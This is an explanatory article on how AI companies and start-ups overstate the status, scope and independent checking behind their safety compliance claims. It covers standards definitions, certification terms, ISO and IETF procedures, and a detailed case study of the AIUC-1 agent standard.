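# Overstated claims of standard status and compliance in AI safety documents

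## Standards, certification and the parts of a compliance claim

Much of the safety material published by companies that develop or sell artificial intelligence contains compliance claims, which are statements that a model, a product or the company itself meets the requirements of some document. That document may be an international standard, a law or a self-authored framework, which is a set of safety rules that the company wrote and applies to itself. Start-ups and campaign groups also write such rules. An overclaim is a statement that implies more standing, scope or checking than the facts support. It may be a deliberate deception or a mistake, such as when a marketing team misreads a certificate.

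Compliance claims appear in several kinds of document. A safety framework describes how a developer intends to handle the risks of its systems, and is usually called a "frontier safety framework" when it covers severe risks from the developer's most capable models. A system card is published with a new model and describes the model, the developer's tests and their results. A trust page is the part of a company's website where business customers look for certificates, security reports and policies, often shown as a row of badges. Press releases announce the certificates and frameworks, sometimes in a single sentence. A badge has no room for a qualification that would fit easily into a system card.

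Overstated compliance claims differ from several related practices. Exaggerating what a product can do, such as by advertising a chatbot as a better diagnostician than a doctor, is a false claim about performance and need not involve a standard. "Safetywashing" means presenting work as a contribution to AI safety when it does little to improve safety, for example because it mainly makes models more capable. "Ethics washing" means adopting principles, advisory boards or pledges to appear responsible, often in the hope of preventing regulation. A compliance claim is easier to check than any of these because it refers to a particular document, and anyone with a copy can compare the claim with it.

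### What counts as a standard

In ordinary English, "standard" is a loose word. *International Standards and the WTO* (2002), by the trade lawyer Charnovitz, describes uses of "international standard" ranging from a binding treaty rule to a prevailing market trend. English also uses "standard" for both what French calls a *norme*, a document that lays down rules, and what it calls an *étalon*, a reference used in measurement, such as a reference weight. ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (1996) separates the two meanings and deals only with documents. ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies, and IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, its counterpart for electrical technology.

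That vocabulary, known as Guide 2, contains the best-known formal definition. It defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The current edition is ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), and the wording also appears in ISO/IEC's *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019). Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It is reached through a process that tries to consider every party's views and reconcile conflicting arguments. The definition in ISO (1976) already included consensus and approval by a recognized body, but it accepted "general approval" as an alternative to consensus and also required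 public availability.

The second definition comes from international trade law. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement), part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, takes most of its terms from Guide 2 but defines "standard" differently. A recognised body must still approve the document, and compliance must be voluntary, since a mandatory document counts as a "technical regulation". Consensus is no longer required, and an explanatory note in the annex says that the agreement also covers documents "that are not based on consensus". The agreement does not cover services. The annex does not define "recognised body", although much depends on which bodies qualify. Charnovitz did not adopt the recognition condition in his own study because new and unrecognised bodies can have influence in an interdependent economy. His objection is fair as a description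 of how markets behave, but having influence does not make a body recognised.

The US government has a third approach. OMB (2016), the Office of Management and Budget in the White House, tells federal agencies in its Circular A-119 to use "voluntary consensus standards" in place of standards that the government writes for itself, except where that would be unlawful or impractical. The circular has two layers. Its definition of a plain "standard" is very wide and takes in rules, guidelines, test methods, terminology and management practices, with no condition about who wrote them or how. Two things are outside it: professional standards of personal conduct, and "institutional codes of ethics". A *voluntary consensus* standard has to meet a much stricter test. It must come from a body whose process has five attributes:

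- Openness: interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives notice of meetings, allows time to review drafts, gives participants access to one another's objections and resolves conflicts impartially.
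- Appeals: participants can bring procedural complaints to an impartial process.
- Consensus: the body reaches general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of comments and objections.

A standard that includes patented technology must also come under a clear licensing policy before OMB treats it as a voluntary consensus standard.

| | ISO/IEC, Guide 2 | WTO, TBT Agreement | OMB, Circular A-119 |
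|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Necessary | Unnecessary | Necessary only for a "voluntary consensus standard" |
| Approval | By a recognised body | By a recognised body | No condition for a "standard"; a body with the five attributes for a "voluntary consensus standard" |
| Compliance | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary only | No condition in the definition of "standard" |
| Outside the definition | Documents without consensus or approval | Services; mandatory documents | Codes of ethics; professional standards of personal conduct |

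A set of safety rules that one AI company drafts and its own board approves is not a standard under Guide 2, because there was no consensus among the interests concerned and no recognised body approved it. The TBT definition excludes it for the second reason alone. Under Circular A-119, its status depends on its content. A statement of values looks like an institutional code of ethics, so it would not be a standard of any kind. Rules that specify test methods and thresholds for a product could well qualify as a "standard" in the wide sense, but not as a voluntary consensus standard, because a document that one company writes alone fails the balance condition.

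The five attributes describe how people made a document, not whether its rules are good. A balanced committee can agree on weaker requirements than a single firm would write alone.

### Company standards and private standards

A company does not make a false claim merely by calling its own rules a standard, because "company standard" and "private standard" are both established terms. A private standard is a specification that a company, a consortium or a campaign group issues outside the formal standards bodies. According to ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), people have long recognised a layer of industry and company standards below the international, regional and national ones, for use within a firm, between firms or in contracts with suppliers.

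ISO described three groups of private standards. In information technology, companies began forming consortia to write specifications in the late 1980s. These were often closed groups at first, whose members wanted to beat a rival approach in the market. Many later opened up, and some of their specifications became de facto international standards. In food retailing, groups of leading companies set rules for their suppliers; the Global Food Safety Initiative began in 2000 at the request of retailers' chief executives. The third group covers social and environmental matters such as sustainable forestry, fair trade and carbon footprints, and its authors range from retailers' consortia to campaigning organisations. ISO called this group the most diverse and noted that its standards often come with claims, certificates and labels. AI safety frameworks arrived later, but many have the same mix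 of authors and also come with labels.

The paper cautions that listeners may take the word "private" to mean "lesser" or "self-serving", which ISO considered misleading. Read broadly, the term covers every standard from outside government, and some trade officials had applied it to ISO's own work. Private specifications can also become formal international standards, as Adobe's Portable Document Format (PDF) did through ISO. US policy also allows for private standards, since OMB lets agencies use other standards where no suitable consensus standard exists or where one would be ineffective.

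In its conclusions, ISO also warned that any organisation can say it has developed a "standard" and set up a certification or labelling scheme around it, yet "not all standards are created equal". ISO feared that a growing number of private standards would confuse users, and that claims of conformity based on inconsistent methods would undermine the standards themselves. It urged people to distinguish private standards from international ones in their writing, and to reserve "international standard" for documents from a process that is open worldwide and follows the WTO's principles. ISO has an interest here, since private schemes compete with its own publications and the remedy it proposed was closer cooperation with the formal system. The advice is still sound, because readers who don't know that a company wrote its own standard may give it the weight of an ISO document.

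### Who checks, and what the result is called

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000, defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that specified requirements are met. The object of the assessment can be a product, process, service, management system, person, organisation or claim. A specified requirement is simply a "need or expectation that is stated". It may be detailed or general, and it need not come from a formal standard. An independent body can therefore carry out a conformity assessment, as defined here, against rules that the client wrote.

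Carnahan and Phelps (2018) describe the usual sequence in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Someone gathers evidence about the object by testing, inspection or audit, and someone then decides whether the evidence shows that the object meets the requirements. If it does, the next step is an attestation, which is a formal statement that the object meets them. Later checks, known as surveillance, can support the statement over time. Test results alone are not an attestation. For example, a system card that reports how often a model refused dangerous requests contains test results, but it contains no claim of conformity unless someone has compared those results with a requirement and stated the outcome.

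The names for attestations depend on who makes them, and ISO/IEC distinguish three kinds of party. The first party is the person or organisation that provides the object being assessed, or is itself that object. Designers, owners, investors and advertisers count as first parties. An outside consultant who acts on the provider's behalf and under its control does too, so hiring an external firm does not by itself make an assessment independent. A second party, such as a purchaser, a regulator or a consumer group that represents buyers, has a user's interest in the object. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. By these definitions, a campaign group that grades AI companies on behalf of the public may well be a second party, even if it has no connection with the companies.

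A first party's attestation is called a declaration, or self-declaration in everyday terms. Certification is attestation by a third party. ISO's website describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. There is no special word for a second party's attestation. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide on the website StandardsPortal, includes a table of which activities each party may perform, and it reserves certification for third parties. A footnote adds that manufacturers do certify, and that this is called a supplier's declaration of conformity. The everyday verb "certify" causes much trouble because "We certify that our system meets these rules" is correct English for a self-declaration, but many readers will take it to mean that someone else checked the system.

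Self-declaration is a legitimate form of assessment, but it should not be described as a stronger one. OMB lists the supplier's declaration alongside testing, inspection and certification and states no preference among them. According to *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, checks should be more rigorous and independent when the risk of non-compliance is higher, because too much checking adds cost and delay, while too little leaves buyers without confidence.

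Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial, so it applies to certifiers, not their clients. An AI developer that calls itself "accredited" for safety has usually confused accreditation with certification. Accreditation is optional, and ISO warns that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO does not certify anyone, so a company that says it was "certified by ISO" is wrong even if it holds a valid certificate to an ISO standard from a certification body.

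Accountants have their own meaning for "attestation". An attestation report such as SOC 2, which often appears on technology companies' trust pages, is an accountant's opinion on an organisation's controls over matters like security and confidentiality. It is not a certificate, although companies often write "SOC 2 certified".

### Taking a claim apart

Suppose that a developer announces: "Our model is certified to the X safety standard." To know what the sentence is worth, a reader needs five pieces of information:

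1. what someone assessed
2. against which document, and which version of it
3. what standing that document has
4. who did the checking
5. for what scope and dates

The sentence answers some of these questions only in part, and the reader has to guess the rest. Any one of the five parts can be overstated while the other four are accurate, so each case below changes only one part.

The object of a compliance claim is the thing that was assessed. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international consensus standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures by which a developer builds and oversees its models. An independent certifier can examine a developer's management system and issue a genuine, current certificate without assessing the model. If the press office then writes "our model" where the certificate has "our management system", it turns a claim about how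 the company works into a claim about the safety of its product. A smaller version of this error can occur when the certifier assessed the model together with its safety filters, but customers can also buy access to it without them.

A compliance claim can mislead readers about which version of a document it refers to. ISO/IEC distinguish a superseded standard, which a newer one has replaced, from a withdrawn standard, which its publisher has discontinued because it no longer represents the most current or reliable technical information. If a developer holds a certificate to the 2023 edition of X but omits the year, readers may assume it means the latest edition. The problem is worse when a developer writes its own framework, because it can change the requirements at any time, including just before an assessment. Without a version number or a date, "the X safety standard" may not refer to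 any fixed text.

The document's contents can fall short of its title as well. In explaining how to build new terms from old ones, ISO/IEC define a safety standard as a standard concerned with freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. A standard that covers the cord but not the heating element will not provide confidence in the pot's electrical safety, even if the pot passes every test. Similarly, if X contains requirements only for recording and reporting incidents, a model's operator can satisfy all of them while the model is still dangerous, and a reader who sees "safety" in the title may not realize this.

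For the third part, suppose that an independent certifier tested the right model against the right version, but the developer wrote X itself. Every word of the announcement is then defensible, because X is a private standard and certification to private standards is common. But "the X safety standard" sounds like a document that exists apart from the company, which others use and some recognised body has approved. Adjectives can exaggerate its status further. "Industry standard" implies that competitors have adopted the document, and "international standard" implies the open process that ISO described. Mentioning a standards body nearby has a similar effect, even if the developer has only sent it a draft, which is several stages short of approval. The developer can avoid these impressions by adding "which we wrote ourselves" to the announcement.

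Suppose a document says a developer is "certified" to a formal consensus standard, but the developer's own engineers did the assessment. Even if they were thorough and reached the right answer, they produced a self-declaration, and "certified" wrongly implies that a third party attested to the result. Developers also often hire specialist companies to test a model before release, and under ISO/IEC 17000 this remains a first-party activity if the outside firm acts for the developer and under its control. Payment alone does not settle whether this is the case, because certifiers normally charge their clients too. It depends on the terms of the engagement, namely who chose the tests, who could stop the work, and who decided what to publish. Even an entirely independent laboratory may have supplied only test results without an attestation, in which case the developer could accurately say "independently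 tested" but not "certified".

The remaining parts of a compliance claim are its scope and date. ISO/IEC use "scope of attestation" for the range of objects, or of their characteristics, that a statement of conformity covers. A certificate might cover the English-language version of a model, as sold to business customers from one data centre, based on tests in January. By November, the developer might have added other languages and a consumer app, and retrained the model twice under the same name, while its trust page still says "Our model is certified". That statement was a slight simplification in January but is seriously misleading by November. A claim can become overstated in this way without being edited, which is a particular problem for software that its developer keeps changing. A date and a link to the certificate would let readers see how much the product has changed since the assessment.

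## How a document becomes a standard

A document's status depends on which steps of a standards body's procedure it has completed, and company announcements often leave this out. A document can be "submitted to ISO" or "published by BSI" without any body having approved it as a standard.

### The ISO route

ISO/IEC (2026) set out their procedure in Part 1 of their Directives, the rulebook for their technical committees. This edition is the first common to both organisations, and ISO (2026) told its members by letter that the edition would apply from 5 October 2026.

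Only national standards bodies can vote in this system, so companies take part through staff whom a national body nominates as experts. In each committee, the countries that undertake to participate actively are P-members, and those that mainly observe are O-members. Outside organisations can apply for "liaison" status, which lets them comment but not vote. The highest category of liaison also lets them propose new work. Liaison organisations must be non-profit and have a process for reaching consensus among their own stakeholders, and those in the highest category must also have an open membership across a broad region or the world. Some campaign groups could meet these conditions, but a start-up that sells products could not.

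A project can begin with a preliminary stage, in which a committee explores a subject that is not ready for drafting. The first formal step is a new work item proposal. P-members vote on it by correspondence, normally over 12 weeks, and it passes if two-thirds of those voting approve and enough of them promise experts. Committees with up to 16 P-members need experts from at least four countries, and larger committees need five. The project then enters the committee's work programme and receives a number. A company that cites an ISO project number may therefore be referring to a document that exists only as an outline.

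In the preparatory stage, a working group of experts writes a working draft and revises it until the group reaches consensus. The text then goes to the whole committee as a committee draft for at least eight weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to all of them. The chair judges whether the P-members have reached consensus. If an important interest keeps opposing the draft, the committee's leaders must hear it and try in good faith to resolve the dispute, but the opponents have no veto. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of P-members is enough for the draft to advance. The chair can skip the committee stage if the experts already agree, although ISO and IEC advise against this where it could compromise consensus or quality.

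At the enquiry stage, ISO sends the text, now called a Draft International Standard (DIS), to all national bodies, which have 12 weeks to vote on it. ISO prints a warning on the cover that the draft "may not be referred to as an International Standard until published as such". If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the committee normally sends out a Final Draft International Standard for a second vote, which lasts six weeks. National bodies can then only accept or reject the text, because the rules allow no further technical changes. ISO publishes an approved standard within six weeks.

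Many projects never become standards. ISO and IEC give a project 36 months to reach the approval stage, with a single extension of up to 12 months, and automatically cancel it if it misses the deadline. A developer that says it is "aligned with the forthcoming ISO standard" may be aligned with a draft that will change or never be published.

### A vote that passes one threshold and fails the other

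Both the DIS and the final draft must satisfy two conditions:

1. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour.
2. No more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those of countries that are not P-members, are against.

Abstentions don't count. Nor do votes against that come without technical comments, so a country cannot block a draft without giving a technical reason.

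Suppose a committee has 30 P-members, of which 20 vote for a draft, 8 vote against and 2 abstain. Another 12 countries also vote, 9 for and 3 against, and every country that votes against gives technical comments. Among P-members, 20 of the 28 votes that count (71.4%) are in favour, so the draft meets the first condition. Across all countries, 11 of 40 votes (27.5%) are against, so it fails the second and is not approved. The draft would have passed if one of the 3 opponents outside the P-members had voted for it instead, since 10 of 40 is exactly a quarter. It would also have passed if two of the 11 opponents had sent no technical comments, because their votes would not have counted and 9 of 38 (23.7%) would have been against.

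A draft can also fail the first condition and meet the second. If P-members vote 18 to 10 in favour, only 64.3% of them support the draft. If 16 other countries all vote for it, 10 of the 44 votes are against, or 22.7%.

In the first example, the draft's supporters could truthfully announce that 29 of 40 countries had voted for it, without mentioning that it had failed. After such a result, the chair can put a revised draft to another vote, return it to the committee for comments, or turn it into a draft Technical Specification, which is a lesser type of document. The committee can also cancel the project.

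### Internet-Drafts and RFCs

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical rules, works without national delegations. Anyone can post a proposal, called an Internet-Draft, on its website. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) sets the IETF's rules for making standards, which were still in force in September 2026. A proposed replacement with the same title (Salz and Bradner, 2026), itself an Internet-Draft, states that Internet-Drafts "have no formal status". A draft expires if its author leaves it unchanged for six months, and each one carries a notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress".

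The expiry date has little effect in practice. Carpenter (2026), in *Some Anachronisms and Gaps in IETF Standards Process Documents*, calls it "illusory" because the IETF keeps a public archive of every draft, and some authors post a new version every six months without significant changes. He adds that IETF participants routinely cite drafts in other drafts and in finished documents, for sound practical reasons. That is a fair defence of citing drafts among engineers who know what a draft is, but a customer who follows a link from a company's website to a page on the IETF's site doesn't have that background.

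Finished IETF documents are published as Requests for Comments (RFCs). In *Making an RFC in Today's IETF*, Huston (2024) counted 39,719 Internet-Drafts and 8,225 RFCs since June 1989, a conversion rate of about 21%. He put the time from draft to RFC at six to eight years, roughly four times as long as 20 years earlier. The share of drafts that become standards is lower, because many RFCs are not standards.

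Salz and Bradner describe two levels on the IETF's standards track. A document becomes a Proposed Standard when the IETF's steering group approves it after significant community review. It can later become an Internet Standard, again with the steering group's approval, if there is significant implementation and successful experience of using it. RFCs labelled Experimental, Informational or Historic are outside the track and "are not Internet Standards in any sense". They are numbered in the same way as the others, so a reader cannot tell a document's status from a label like "RFC 1796".

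RFC 1796, *Not All RFCs are Standards* (Huitema, Postel and Crocker, 1995), explains the position on this problem of the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the IETF's work. The board said that publication as an RFC brought no more recognition than publication in a regular journal, contrary to what many people believed. The first page of each RFC gives its status, but people who quoted RFCs sometimes left the status out. "Misguided vendors" might then claim conformance to a document that only looked like an official specification, and their customers might believe that they were buying an Internet standard.

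Huitema and colleagues thought this was mostly confusion. They reported "very little evidence" that vendors were deliberately passing off informational or experimental RFCs as standards, though they gave no figures and did not describe looking for such cases. The board rejected publishing standards in a separate series because it valued a single archive and saw no evidence that other arrangements would cause less confusion. It preferred to publicise each document's status better, for example by citing the extra "STD" number that full Internet Standards receive. This helps readers who look up a document's status, but not those who only see a vendor's claim.

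The confusion persisted, and the network engineer Warren Kumari eventually responded with a joke draft, *Just because it's an Internet-Draft doesn't mean anything... at all* (Kumari, 2026). In it, he complains that journalists and others keep citing some Internet-Draft as proof of what "the IETF thinks", even after patient explanations. He filled the draft with nonsense, including a claim that the ancient Egyptians built the pyramids to sharpen razors and a section addressed to cats, added because a colleague threatened to block consensus without it. Kumari, who comments that "drivel which endures remains drivel", first posted the draft in 2014 and had revised it more than 20 times by March 2026.

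The header of this draft gives its intended status as "Standards Track", because authors fill in that field themselves. Below it is the usual notice that the author submitted the draft "in full conformance" with two IETF documents, BCP 78 and BCP 79. The notice is true, but those documents cover copyright and patents, not whether a draft makes sense. Anyone can label a serious proposal the same way. *IPv8* (Thain, 2026) proposed a new version of the Internet Protocol in April 2026. It had at least eight companion drafts and was marked for the standards track. The name makes it look like a successor to IPv4 and IPv6, the versions in use. Some start-ups promote their drafts about AI agents as standards in a similar way.

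### Ranks below a full standard

Standards bodies also publish documents that are finished but rank below their full standards. They do this when a subject is changing too fast for a standard, or when the market wants something sooner. ISO and IEC have three main types:

| | Final approval | Can contain requirements | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Yes | No fixed limit |
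| Technical Specification (TS) | Two-thirds of P-members voting | Yes | No fixed limit |
| Publicly Available Specification (PAS) | Simple majority of P-members voting | Yes | Six years, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report (TR) | Simple majority of P-members voting | No | No fixed limit |

A committee can publish a Technical Specification because the subject is still developing or because its draft failed to win approval as an International Standard. Two specifications can offer competing solutions to the same problem, as long as neither conflicts with an International Standard, so a company may follow one that its competitors rejected.

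The PAS offers outside organisations a quicker route. A committee can write one to meet an urgent market need, or it can adopt a document that an external organisation has already published. The chair can start the adoption ballot, which lasts eight weeks and needs only a simple majority. The resulting text is an ISO publication, but it has not passed the two-part vote that an International Standard needs. If its promoters call it "an ISO standard", they overstate its status.

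ISO/IEC require Technical Reports to be "entirely informative". They must not contain requirements, recommendations or permissions, or imply that they do, so there is nothing in them to comply with. For example, a developer can say that it consulted ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers functional safety and AI systems, but a claim to be "compliant with ISO/IEC TR 5469" has no meaning.

Other bodies draw similar lines, and several of them print a notice to that effect in the documents:

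- The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) develops standards for the web, which it calls Recommendations. These go through wide public review, evidence of working implementations and a review by the consortium's members. It also hosts Community Groups, which anyone can propose and which need only five supporters to start. Their reports carry the notice that the document "is not a W3C Standard nor is it on the W3C Standards Track".
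- BSI, the British national standards body, publishes its own Publicly Available Specifications, which are separate from ISO's despite the shared name. An outside sponsor, such as a company or a government department, usually commissions and pays for them. BSI's traditional wording is that a PAS "is not to be regarded as a British Standard".
- DIN, its German counterpart, publishes a type of document called DIN SPEC. A small consortium can write one in a few months without the full consensus that a German standard needs, and DIN does not count the result as part of the body of German standards.
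- CEN, one of the European standards organisations, publishes workshop agreements. The participants in a workshop approve the text among themselves, without a vote of CEN's national members. The foreword warns that the agreement "can in no way be held as being an official standard".

These notices are clear and come from the publisher itself, so they could be a model for labelling company frameworks. However, they appear only in the document, so a supplier who writes "meets BSI PAS 1234" on a trust page repeats the well-known name and the number without the disclaimer.

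### Government documents called standards

Governments also use the word "standard" for documents that did not come from a standards body. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for example, is a government template in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use.

Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard is a closer parallel to company safety frameworks. The federal industry department and its National AI Centre published it in September 2024. It set out ten voluntary "guardrails" for organisations that develop or deploy AI, on matters such as accountability, risk management, testing, human oversight and record-keeping. The department drew on existing work, including the international management system standard ISO/IEC 42001, but Standards Australia, the national standards body, did not develop or approve the document through its own process.

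The title of Australia's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* fit the wide definition of "standard" in the US government's Circular A-119, but not ISO/IEC's definition, because the guardrails did not go through a formal consensus process. A company that announced "We comply with Australia's AI safety standard" would have quoted the title almost exactly, yet many readers would have assumed that the rules were law or that a standards committee had written them. In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the document with the more accurately titled *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which reduced the ten guardrails to six essential practices.

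### A dispute over who counts as a standards body

A lawsuit in the United States raised the question of whether the organisation behind a document was a standards body at all. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) writes rules for testing security software. Its members include companies that make such software and some of the laboratories that test it. NSS Labs, a testing company and itself a member, sued AMTSO and several other members in September 2018. It alleged that the defendants had colluded on rules that put certain testers at a disadvantage, and had then refused to deal with those who did not follow them (Contreras, 2019, *Understanding "Balance" Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*).

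AMTSO's status mattered because US antitrust law treats some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without a full inquiry into their effects. A 2004 act exempts standards development organisations from this treatment while they are developing standards. Courts must instead weigh whether their conduct was reasonable. To qualify, an organisation must develop voluntary consensus standards through procedures with the same five attributes that Circular A-119 lists, including balance. Symantec, a security company and one of AMTSO's main members, asked the court to dismiss the per se claims, arguing that this exemption applied.

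The Justice Department intervened in June 2019 and argued that the court should not dismiss NSS's claims yet, because AMTSO's status under the act was a question of fact that the court could not settle from the pleadings. According to NSS's complaint, AMTSO's members were mainly security companies, with only a few testers. If that was right, AMTSO might lack the balance the act requires, though the department did not say that it did. NSS dropped the suit late in 2019, so the court never decided whether AMTSO qualified, and the word "Standards" in its name did not settle the question. The same doubt could arise about a group in which AI developers write the rules for the outside evaluators who test their models.

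Balance is hard to measure, even in established organisations. Contreras, a law professor who has served as legal counsel to the IETF, gives the example of ASTM International, a large American standards body. An ASTM committee can vote on a standard only if its user, consumer and general-interest members together are at least as numerous as its producers. But a study in the 1970s found that smaller working groups, drawn largely from industry, did much of the detailed drafting. Consumers and other scattered groups often lack the money or expertise to take part. Contreras doubts that fixed quotas achieve their purpose, which suggests that a balanced membership list is only weak evidence of a balanced process.

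A final vote does not guarantee balance either. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the US electrical code, was due to vote at its annual meeting on allowing plastic tubing for electrical wires. Steel producers saw a threat to their own tubing and, as Contreras recounts, agreed to pack the meeting with new members whose only task was to vote against the proposal. They recruited 230 people, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal, reasoning that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them. The maker of the plastic tubing then sued under antitrust law, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld the judgment in the maker's favour.

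## Startups and campaign groups that call their own documents standards

A start-up can publish a standard without going through any of these bodies. AIUC-1, for example, sets requirements for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or moving data, often without a person approving each step. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, publishes AIUC-1, certifies agents against it and arranges insurance for them.

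### What AIUC-1 contains and how certification works

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* accurately calls AIUC-1 "a private assurance standard". The company submitted the response in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, and attached the 15 July 2026 edition of AIUC-1. That edition has 51 requirements on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Its title, "The Standard for AI Agent Security, Safety, and Reliability", omits the word "private" and uses "The", which implies that there are no competing standards.

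Some of the requirements involve specific tests. For instance, outside experts must check at least every three months whether an agent can use its tools without authorisation or reach restricted information. Others can be met with paperwork. For example, a vendor must "implement or document guardrails" to prevent catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, advises buyers to look at the testing behind the safety and society requirements, because documentation alone can satisfy some of them.

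To get a certificate, a vendor chooses which agent to submit and hires an auditor that AIUC has accredited. The auditor examines the vendor's policies and controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a certified vendor, this usually takes 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

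The testing can be extensive. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company and an early certificate holder, reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. But *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, a company that sells this kind of testing, notes that AIUC has published no procedure for failed quarterly tests, so buyers don't know how long an agent could keep its certificate after failing.

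AIUC revises the document every quarter and publishes a change history. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added many controls for voice agents. A certificate that lasts a year can therefore span several editions, and a buyer cannot tell from "AIUC-1 certified" which one applied. AIUC sensibly recommended to the FSB that assurance records identify the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, and the exact configuration that the assessors examined.

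### Who wrote AIUC-1

AIUC told the FSB that it develops AIUC-1 itself. AIUC's partners and supporters give several other accounts of who wrote the document, some much grander.

LRQA, a certification company piloting AIUC-1 audits, gives an account fairly close to AIUC's. It names AIUC as the developer, "in partnership with" institutions such as MITRE, Stanford and MIT, and says more than 100 enterprise risk leaders gave feedback. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit and contributor, writes that the standard "is developed through the AIUC-1 Consortium". The chief executive of Schellman, the first accredited auditor, credits "a consortium of 60+ enterprise security leaders" and does not mention AIUC in that sentence.

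Secondhand accounts are less reliable. A promotional website called *AIUC-1*, which offers a guide for Latin American companies, says that "100+ Fortune 500 CISOs built AIUC-1" (CISOs are chief information security officers). Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author had recently joined the consortium, attributes the document to "the AI Use Case Consortium", a name that fits the initials but leaves out the company that issues the certificates.

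This is probably mostly carelessness, but it changes what a buyer would conclude. If a hundred security chiefs had written the requirements, they would be customers setting terms for their suppliers, whereas a company that wrote the requirements after consulting them could have ignored any of their comments.

Descriptions of the document have also become grander. At the launch, AIUC described it as "a security and risk framework" and as "SOC-2 for AI agents" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Schellman's chief executive now calls it "the reference standard for AI agents", and LRQA calls it the "world's first AI agent standard" in a headline. ElevenLabs calls it the first "independent" standard. It is independent of ElevenLabs, which did not write it, but not of the company that issues the certificates.

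arc42's *AIUC-1*, an entry in an outside reference site on software quality, is more cautious. Its subtitle is "(attempt of an) AI agent standard", and it states that AIUC is a commercial initiative driven by a single small company and that the author included it because the topic is important.

### AIUC-1 and the five attributes

The US government's five attributes of a consensus process are a fairer test of whether a document is a standard than whether its publisher calls it one. In the table below, "not disclosed" means that AIUC's submission to the FSB does not cover the point.

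| Attribute | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Partly met | AIUC publishes the requirements and the change history. The conditions for joining the consortium are not disclosed. |
| Balance | Not met | Buyers, AI vendors and academics contribute, but one company develops the text and has a commercial interest in its adoption. |
| Due process | Partly met | Readers can follow changes between versions. Notice periods, time for comments and the handling of objections are not disclosed. |
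| Appeals | Not disclosed | The submission mentions no impartial body that would hear a complaint about the drafting process. |
| Consensus | Not disclosed | Contributors give advice, but it is unclear whether AIUC needs their agreement. |

AIUC could fill most of these gaps by publishing its drafting procedure. If the consortium has a binding vote, the result for consensus, and perhaps for balance, might change. On the present evidence, AIUC-1 is a standard under the US circular's broad definition but not a voluntary consensus standard, and AIUC has not claimed in its submission that it is one.

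### The case for a private standard

Formal bodies had left a gap in standards for AI agents. An auditor can certify a developer against ISO/IEC 42001 without testing how its agents respond to attacks. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, began setting up a focus group on trustworthy agents only in July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*. Such groups prepare material for later standards but cannot approve them. At its present pace, AIUC would revise its document 12 times in the 36 months that an ISO project is allowed to reach the approval stage, which is a considerable advantage for technology that changes this quickly.

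AIUC's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that regulation from above is "hard to get right" and that AI companies were already retreating from their voluntary commitments. He saw insurance as an alternative to both. Drivers pay less to insure a car that has airbags, and vendors whose agents pass the audit could similarly get better terms, which would give them an incentive to improve safety.

Established organizations have joined as well. BSI sells part of the audit, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor. In October the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, entered a partnership with AIUC. These organizations bring auditing experience and have reputations to lose. An outside auditor's review of the evidence is also an improvement on a vendor's own declaration.

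### The case against

AIUC performs nearly every role in its own certification system. It writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. He also points out that vendors choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business and may gain customers by making audits quick and easy.

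AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest, and that with mandatory liability insurance, insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment.

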